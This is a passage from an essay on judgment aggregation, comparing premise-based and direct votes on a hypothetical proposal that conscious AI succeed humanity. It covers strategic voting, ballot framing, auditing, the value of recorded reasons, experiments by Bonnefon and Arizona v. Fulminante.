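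De Clippel and Eliaz give an example with three voters, three premises and a rule that requires at least two premises to be true. When the first and third premises are true, each voter has a 50% chance of seeing evidence for both, a 25% chance of seeing evidence for the first only, and a 25% chance of seeing evidence for the third only. In every other situation the evidence is perfect. A voter who sees evidence for only one premise can't tell whether it is the only true one. In a direct vote, such voters do best by voting yes a fifth of the time, and the group is then wrong 17.2% of the time. If they report their evidence honestly in a premise vote, the group is wrong 12.5% of the time, because one voter's evidence for the first premise can combine with another's evidence for the third.

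The advantage generally vanishes in large electorates, because the direct vote also becomes almost certain to be right. The die-rolling strategy gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. With 101 voters it is right about 89% of the time, against 98% for an honest premise vote. With 1,001 voters it is right about 99.7% of the time, so a premise vote can do little better. De Clippel and Eliaz also construct an exception. The conclusion is false in one situation and true in two others, and the evidence voters get in the first is a blend of the evidence they get in the other two. Support for the conclusion in a direct vote must then fall between its levels in the other two situations, so the group can't reject the conclusion in the first and accept it in both of the others.

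List's competence threshold of 79.4%, below which a large direct vote wrongly rejects a true conclusion, therefore depends on sincere voting. But the strategies that avoid this error require voters to know a lot about one another. If voters are 70% competent but roll the die because they think they are 60% competent, succession gets 51% of the vote when one premise is false, and a large electorate approves it by mistake. A sincere vote on the premises doesn't require anyone to know how competent the voters are, as long as they are better than chance.

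### When honesty is the best strategy

An organiser would prefer a procedure under which people who share a goal can report what they think. In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) look for one in a model with two premises and separate evidence. They ask when honest reports lead to the best decision that all the evidence would allow, because honest reporting is then an equilibrium for a group with a shared goal. Some voting rule always achieves this, and if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the Bayesian rule described earlier does. But that rule requires the organiser to combine the counts for different premises, whereas a ballot usually has a fixed quota for each.

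Bozbay's thesis gives the exact condition under which fixed quotas can make honest voting lead to the best decision when the conclusion requires both premises. Each premise has a minimum, which is the smallest number of voters who must have evidence for it to make the conclusion more likely than not when everyone has evidence for the other premise. Fixed quotas can work if and only if the conclusion is still more likely than not when both counts are at their minimums. The quotas must then equal those minimums.

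With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, and a 50% prior for each premise, the conclusion is about 65% likely when one premise gets two votes and the other gets three. That is enough to accept it. When each premise gets only two votes, the conclusion is 49% likely and should be rejected. No fixed quotas give both results, because two votes for one premise are enough only when the other has all three. If each prior is 60% instead, two votes for each premise make the conclusion about 60% likely, so a quota of two out of three works.

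The same reasoning applies to the standard rule, which requires a simple majority on each of the three premises. With an odd number of voters and even priors, this rule makes the best use of honest answers only if competence is above 79.4%. Below that level, one-vote margins are too weak to justify approval, as an earlier section showed. Failing this strict test needn't matter much, since such close results may be rare.

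With 101 voters at 55% competence, however, even people who want only the right decision have a reason to lie. Consider a voter whose evidence supports all three premises. Her vote on consciousness matters only if the other 100 people split evenly on it and the other two premises pass. The chance that all three premises are true is then only about 40%, so she should vote no on consciousness. At 60% competence, the chance is about 58%, and she should vote yes.

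### Which model fits a vote on succession

Voters on succession would differ in their goals as well as their evidence. Some would refuse to let AI replace humanity on any terms. Others might agree on the standard rule but disagree about whether wrongly approving succession is twice or a thousand times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In de Clippel and Eliaz's model, even that disagreement counts as a difference in goals. The model suits a whole electorate less well than a panel of consciousness specialists who want to find the truth.

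The outcome-oriented model seems closer to how a public campaign would work. One vote among millions is almost never decisive, so few people would work out what to believe if their own vote were decisive. But a campaign against succession could easily tell its supporters to vote no on everything, and people who think the survival of humanity is at stake would probably agree. Persuading them to roll a die would be much harder. Dietrich and List note that advocates of deliberative democracy often expect public discussion to make people care about reasons. It might do so to some extent, but someone trying to prevent human extinction would see little harm in giving a false answer about machine consciousness.

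A mixed electorate can behave as if the quota were higher. Suppose 30% of people vote no on everything, 10% vote yes on everything, and the other 60% answer honestly. A premise then needs the support of more than two-thirds of the honest voters to pass. If their competence is 60%, a true premise gets only about 46% of the vote and fails, and adding voters makes this failure more certain. Under the standard rule, strategic opponents therefore make the premise-based procedure more cautious, but they also prevent it from approving succession when succession should happen.

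The organiser could give people another reason to care about the answers, for example by using the result on consciousness to decide how the law should protect existing AI systems. That might make some voters more honest, but it would also give others a new reason to lie, as with the owner of the oil company.

### How the questions can reverse the result

Whoever writes the questions can influence the result even if every voter is honest. The next table uses the opinions from the opening example and adds two other questions about consciousness and flourishing, which all three voters answer consistently with their original views.

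| | The AI would be conscious | It would flourish | It would be conscious and flourish | It would be both conscious and flourishing, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) | No (1–2) |

The premise about extinction passes by two to one in every version. If voters answer separate questions about consciousness and flourishing, both premises pass and the group approves succession. If the organiser merges the two questions, the merged question fails and the group rejects succession. Merging all three premises would turn the ballot into a direct vote on the conclusion, so deciding how far to divide the questions is partly choosing between the two procedures.

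In the last column, the result reverses even though nothing is merged. Suppose the ballot asks whether the AI would be conscious, and whether it would be either both conscious and flourishing or neither. A voter's answers to these two questions determine their answers to the original two, so the new ballot collects the same opinions. But the group now finds that the AI would be conscious and that it would have only one of the two properties. It concludes that the AI would not flourish, and rejects succession.

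In a talk titled *Decision Framing in Judgment Aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2007) credited Bovens and Rabinowicz with noticing that the premise-based result can depend on which statements the group treats as premises. In their paper of the same title (2008), they call a procedure *translation invariant* if equivalent ways of framing a problem lead to equivalent results, and argue that procedures should have this property. The merged question is the more practical worry, because nobody would put the odd "both or neither" question on a real ballot.

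Splitting "flourish" into several questions makes succession harder to approve if the new questions add conditions, but it can also make approval easier. If voters already took "flourish" to mean that the AI would be happy, have distinct individuals and make art, then everyone who accepted the original premise accepts each part. Asking about the parts separately can then make succession easier to approve but not harder. For example, if 70% of voters accept each part and their answers are independent, all three parts pass, though only about 34% accept the whole premise.

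A quota above one half gives the organiser another way to influence the result. Suppose each statement needs 60% to pass, and 55% of people think human extinction would not be bad. The statement "human extinction would not be bad" fails, which blocks succession. If the organiser puts "human extinction would be bad" on the ballot instead, it gets 45% and also fails. An organiser who treats every failed statement as false could then announce that extinction would not be bad.

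Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, studies which procedures prevent an organiser from reversing a group's judgment by changing the propositions it considers. Two requirements are central. The group must decide each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, and it must respect any consensus, including an implicit one. In the opening example, all three voters reject the combination of the three premises, although it isn't on the premise ballot, and the premise-based procedure overrides that consensus. Dietrich proves that procedures can almost never satisfy both requirements, so a group can't expect to find a voting rule that makes the choice of questions harmless.

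Someone independent of the organiser can still look for signs that the choice mattered. An auditor with access to the anonymous ballots and the pilot surveys could do the following:

- Recount the ballots as if the organiser had merged some of the questions. Each person's answers show how they would have answered a merged question, so this needs no new vote.
- Test different versions of the ballot on random groups before the vote, including split questions and reversed wordings. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be chance.
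- Ask people in the pilot what they took "flourish" and "extinction" to include, and whether the ballot left out anything that would change their view on succession.
- Compare the official answers with an anonymous survey whose results have no effect on the decision. If far more people reject every premise on the official ballot, some of them are probably voting strategically. In the example with 60%, 65% and 55% support, only about 6% would honestly reject all three if the answers were unrelated. Links between people's honest answers can also raise this figure, so the ballots alone prove little.
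- Check that the organiser published the questions, the connection rule and the quotas before seeing any pilot results. An organiser who already knows how many people hold each combination of opinions can calculate which version of the ballot will produce the preferred result.

Supporters and opponents of succession could also each propose a set of questions, and the auditor could test both. If both sets are reasonable but give opposite results, the premise-based vote hasn't settled the matter, even if the majorities on one ballot were large.

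## Whether the decision must rest on the right reasons

The premise-based procedure never does worse than the direct vote at being right for the right reasons. How much this matters depends on the group's answer. If voters follow the standard rule, both procedures approve succession only when a majority accepts each premise, so a correct yes always rests on correct premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a group can be right about such a conclusion for the wrong reasons only when the conclusion is false.

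The demand for right reasons is therefore a demand about refusals. Suppose a group rejects succession because it thinks the AI would feel nothing, when in fact the AI would be conscious and miserable. The group has made the right choice for a wrong reason, and it isn't obvious that anyone should mind. (Under the mixed rule, approval can be lucky too. A group might permit succession by an AI it wrongly believes to be conscious and flourishing, and be right only because human extinction would not be bad.)

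### Reasons that people can challenge

Pettit wants the reasons for a decision to be public, whether or not they are correct, so that people can challenge them. In the republican tradition he defends, a state's power to tax and punish is arbitrary unless citizens can ask for the reasons behind a decision, dispute them and get a fair hearing. If a group votes on the premises and follows them, citizens can dispute those premises. Arguing about them has little point if the group votes only on the conclusion, because it may decide against what its own majorities on the premises imply.

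Pettit compares such a group to a person with three selves thinking of buying a Volvo. Two of the selves want a car and two think a Volvo is the best car to get, but only one does both. If this person endorsed both reasons and then refused to buy the Volvo, nobody would know how to argue with them. Pettit adds that the result of a direct vote depends on how many people accept each premise and on how far those majorities overlap, and that the overlap is not a reason for anything. A citizen can dispute the claim that the AI would be conscious, but can't argue in the same way with the fact that most people who accept this claim don't also think the AI would flourish.

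The argument applies less well to an electorate than to a committee. Pettit concedes that a large electorate can rarely agree on which considerations are relevant, and that the most one can ask may be that each voter reasons well. But he thinks that any group with a shared purpose builds up a record of judgments that constrains its later ones. For example, a party that has promised lower taxes and more spending is constrained by both promises. An electorate that refused succession would still have to decide how the law should treat AI systems, and any public finding about consciousness would be relevant to that decision.

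Pettit also draws on the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, who describes courts as deciding issues in a conceptual sequence. If a court finds that there was no contract, it need not ask whether there was a breach. A group could likewise vote on consciousness first and go on to flourishing only if the first premise passed. This would save voters' time, but if a premise failed, the group wouldn't learn whether the later ones would have failed too.

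Public reasons help people contest a decision only while there are people left to contest it. If AI replaced humanity quickly, those reasons would be useful only between the vote and its execution. Even then, a direct yes under the standard rule would already show that a majority accepted all three premises. Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would dwindle over generations. If later research undermined the finding that the AI was conscious, the remaining people could point to the recorded reason and start having children again. This safeguard would weaken as the population shrank and the AI came to control more of the resources.

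Public reasons are more useful after a refusal than after an approval, because the people are still there to use them and a no vote on the conclusion doesn't show which premise the voters rejected.

### What a recorded refusal is good for

Hartmann and Sprenger give two practical arguments for getting the reasons right. First, a correct decision made for the wrong reasons can lead to costly revisions. An unsuitable job applicant can challenge a rejection that rests on a false claim, and a guilty defendant can appeal if the court convicted on bad grounds. Second, decision-makers can lose their reputation. If a journal referee rightly recommends rejecting a paper but attacks a sound argument and misses the real flaws, the editor may not use that referee again.

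After a completed succession, no voter would be left to appeal the decision or think less of the group that made it. This is hardly a point in succession's favour, because the risk of appeals and lost respect helps make decision-makers careful.

After a refusal, revision can be useful, and the recorded reason tells people when to consider it.

| Premise that failed | What might reopen the question |
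|---|---|
| The AI would be conscious | A test for consciousness that specialists and the public trust |
| It would flourish if it were conscious | A long record of conscious AI systems living well |
| Human extinction would not be bad | A change in people's values, or a different description of how humanity would end |

If the third premise is the obstacle, no discovery about machines should reopen the question. People can't learn this from a direct vote against the conclusion, so they could demand another vote after every advance in AI.

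A correct refusal made for the wrong reason can lead to a bad decision later. Hartmann and Sprenger imagine a city council that may build a harbour only if there is demand for it and it would not badly affect a nearby marine reserve. The council refuses because it sees no demand, though it believes the reserve would be safe. In fact there is demand, and the harbour would damage the reserve. Hartmann and Sprenger think the mistaken reasons may not matter, because the refusal was correct. But if the council later learned about the demand and nothing about the reserve, it would have no recorded objection left and would build the harbour.

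The same could happen with an AI that would be conscious but would suffer. A group correctly rejects succession if it wrongly believes that the AI would not be conscious, even if it also wrongly believes that a conscious AI would flourish. If scientists later prove that the AI is conscious, the group corrects only the first mistake and wrongly approves succession. With 101 voters at 55% competence, and assuming that human extinction is not bad, the chance of this double mistake is about 2%. The group is more likely to approve such an AI at the first vote, with a chance of about 11%. Still, a group that reopens a refusal should vote again on every premise, including those that passed the first time.

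A group can also vote directly on succession and record its reasons in an anonymous survey that doesn't affect the result. In the earlier example, where the three premises have 60%, 65% and 55% support and people's answers are unrelated, succession would get about 21% in a direct vote. If research convinced everyone that the AI would be conscious, support would rise to about 36%. If everyone also came to think that it would flourish, support would reach 55% and succession would pass. The survey could therefore show what evidence it would take to overturn a direct no. Pettit would still object that the group is inconsistent, because it has published majorities for three premises and refuses to act on them.

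### The case for judging by the outcome

Political theorists disagree about whether a group's members need to agree only on what to do or also on why. The minimal view lets each member keep their reasons private, while the more demanding view requires them to defend their shared reasons in public. Referring to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Pettit describes groups that agree only on what to do as content to leave the theory behind their decisions incomplete.

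The minimal view is attractive when the decision is to refuse succession. A religious believer, a sceptic about machine minds and someone who loves humanity could all refuse without settling their differences. A vote on the premises would make them argue over questions they don't need to resolve, and could approve succession even though all three oppose it. An agreement to approve succession for conflicting reasons would be less reassuring, like the agreement between the two stockbrokers.

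Supporters of the minimal view can also say that a refusal may be correct even if voters reach it on mistaken grounds. The humans who survive because of it are no worse off for the voters' confusion about consciousness. Bovens and Rabinowicz use "collective knowledge" to mean true conclusions supported by the right reasons. They allow that some democrats may care more about reaching true conclusions than about having such knowledge, and they warn that even those who prize knowledge should not take accuracy lightly.

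With weak voters, deciding correctly conflicts with deciding for the right reasons. In the earlier case of 101 voters with 52% competence, the premise-based procedure was right about five percentage points less often than the direct vote, but it had a 28% chance of being right for the right reasons, against almost zero for the direct vote. If a correct decision is worth one point, having the right reasons would have to add about a fifth of a point to make up for the lost accuracy. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The premise-based procedure would wrongly approve succession about 9% of the time, which the direct vote would almost never do. Someone who thinks a false yes is much worse than a false no would need the right reasons to add far more than a fifth of a point. With more competent voters, the premise-based procedure is better on both measures.

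### When every voter opposes the result

In the opening example, the premise-based procedure approves succession although all three voters oppose it. This is the most serious objection to the procedure, and it doesn't depend on the probabilities. An irreversible decision that nobody supports seems to have no claim on the people it would bind.

A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about Pettit's argument, makes one version of the objection. The commenter argues that two judges who find for the defendant on different grounds still both find for the defendant, and that there is no single majority, since a different one forms on each question. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, makes a similar distinction precise with a logic that has two kinds of "and". One lets a different coalition support each part of a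 statement, and the other needs a single coalition that supports both. In the opening example, only the first kind of "and" can join the three premises. The voters accepted the standard rule as a guide to their own reasoning, and they could fairly say that they never agreed to apply it to a set of premises that no single person accepts in full.

The commenter also suggests that the two judges may hardly disagree. One thinks the defendant's act falls outside the contract's definition, and the other thinks the definition doesn't cover the act. The same might be true of Voters 1 and 2. One says the AI would feel nothing, and the other says it would have experiences of a sort, but none that could make its life go well. Both doubt that anyone would be there to benefit, but the ballot counts this shared doubt as two separate minority views.

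The usual reply is that each voter may be wrong about one premise while the group is right about all of them. For example, three mathematicians checking a three-step proof might each reject it because of a fault in a different step, which the other two think is sound. If each of them judges a step correctly 90% of the time, and each step was beforehand as likely to be sound as not, the proof has about a 73% chance of being correct, although all three reject it.

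At 60% competence the chance is only 22%, as calculated in an earlier section, so with three voters the reply works only if competence is above 79.4%. Larger margins would lower that requirement. The reply also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, that the extinction premise has a right answer, and that the voters would accept succession if they came to accept all three premises. The mathematicians can also try to resolve their disagreement by going through the disputed steps together. If a voter on succession still rejects a premise after hearing the others' best arguments, that is some evidence that the disagreement isn't due to a slip.

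In a large electorate, unanimous opposition to succession would be suspicious. If two-thirds of voters accept each premise and each voter's answers are independent of one another, about 30% accept all three, 44% reject exactly one, 22% reject two and 4% reject all three. If everybody rejects exactly one, voters almost certainly didn't judge the premises separately. Perhaps each voter started out opposed to succession and then rejected whichever premise was easiest to doubt. If those rejections were spread evenly, each premise would pass with 67% whether or not it was true. The majorities would then be no evidence for the premises, and the reply would fail.

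Another problem is that many people might accept the third premise only because the ballot describes a gradual and voluntary extinction. If everyone opposes succession, people won't voluntarily stop having children to make way for AI, so the group could carry out its decision only by force, imposing a kind of extinction that the voters never judged acceptable.

Pettit's position allows a group to avoid this result. In a case he takes from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant should get a new trial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or somebody forced a confession. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. Both grounds fail by two to one, although two judges favour a new trial. Pettit agrees that refusing the new trial would be implausible. He suggests that the judges could revise one of their votes on the grounds, treat the two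 grounds as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if they all reject it, since the worst mistake would be to deny a deserving defendant a new trial. If wrongly approving succession is the worst mistake, the equivalent rule would be to accept a premise only if every member does. In the opening example, no premise would pass and the group would refuse succession. A national electorate would never approve anything under that rule, so the remedy suits a small panel at most.

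### Which procedure people prefer

In 2007, Bonnefon ran the first experiment on this choice, reported in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* The 1,092 participants read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new job that required two qualities. Four of the seven thought she had the first quality and four thought she had the second, but only two thought she had both. Participants then rated which procedure they agreed with more. Each participant read one of four versions, which varied whether the job was coveted or unwanted and whether the two qualities went together easily or seldom did.

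| Job | Qualities | Preferred separate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Compatible | 35% |
| Unwanted | Seldom found together | 42% |
| Coveted | Compatible | 50% |
| Coveted | Seldom found together | 52% |

In this example, separate votes send the employee to the new job and a single vote keeps her where she is. People were more willing to use separate votes when doing so favoured the employee. But their choice depended much more on how simple they found each procedure than on either change to the story, and on average they found the single vote simpler.

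Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, tested whether the same person would switch procedures when the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", again with four votes for each and two for both. After some unrelated tasks, they saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated". In the positive version, 61% reached the conclusion implied by the separate votes on each quality, but only 45% did in the negative version. A second experiment with 244 people used "or" instead of "and", so three experts accepted each quality and five accepted at least one. The single vote on the conclusion was followed by 57% in the positive version and 44% in the negative one. In all four cases, most people chose the procedure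 that gave the more favorable verdict on the employee.

Bonnefon suggests that the wording affects which mistake people worry about, such as overlooking a good employee or condemning one unfairly. The positive version always came first, so the order may have affected the results, though he considers this unlikely. Psychology students recruited the participants from people they knew, and nobody had anything at stake.

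These results are weak evidence of how many people would prefer either procedure for a vote on succession, but they suggest that preferences are weak enough for wording to change them. People might prefer separate votes if the ballot were about whether AI "deserves to inherit the future", and a single vote if it were about whether humanity "should die out". Participants also knew what result each procedure would give before they chose between them, as people would if the two procedures had already given different results. A group can avoid some of this problem by choosing its procedure before anyone knows the result.

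Bonnefon also describes earlier research that bears on whether losers would accept the outcome. Juries that worked through the evidence before discussing a verdict were more thorough and more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. In a 1991 experiment by Kameda, people whose judgment lost were more likely to agree with the group's decision if the group had discussed the separate elements. People who went through the premises together might therefore resent a yes less than people who only read the result. But they would have to accept the end of their own species, which is much harder than accepting a verdict about someone else.

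### Arizona v. Fulminante

In 1991 the US Supreme Court faced a case in which voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion pointed to different results. Oreste Fulminante, under sentence of death for murdering his stepdaughter, had confessed in prison to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who had offered him protection from other prisoners. The Court had to decide whether he should get a new trial. Five of the nine justices found that the informant had coerced the confession. A different five held that a coerced confession does not require a new trial if it was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the verdict. Eight justices gave a view on whether this confession was harmless, and five of them found that the state had not shown that it was.

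| Justices | The informant coerced the confession | The confession was not harmless | New trial, on their own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | No | No |
| Souter | No | No view | No |
| Majority | Yes (5–4) | Yes (5–3) | No (4–5) |

The findings on the issues required a new trial, but only four justices would have ordered one on their own views. Kennedy still thought that the informant had not coerced the confession, but he accepted the majority's contrary finding, explaining that the Arizona court needed a clear instruction in a death-penalty case. His vote gave Fulminante a new trial, five to four. Porello reduces the case to three justices, one who accepts both premises and two who each reject a different one, as in the contract example.

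Kennedy's vote shows that someone can think a premise false and still treat the group's finding as binding. If an organiser published the results on the premises before holding a direct vote on succession, some voters might do the same. In the example with 60%, 65% and 55% support, about 36% of the opponents would have to switch as Kennedy did for succession to pass. Pettit treats such switching as a reason to doubt that courts are a good model, because a judge who switches no longer reports their own view of the case.

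Kennedy also had reasons that voters on succession would lack. He could see that his vote would decide the case, and he could explain in writing why he cast it against his own view. The lower court needed an instruction it could follow, whereas refusing succession requires nobody to do anything. Most importantly, if Kennedy was wrong to defer, the state could still convict Fulminante without the confession at a new trial, where another jury would examine the evidence, whereas voters who approved succession would have no chance to reconsider.
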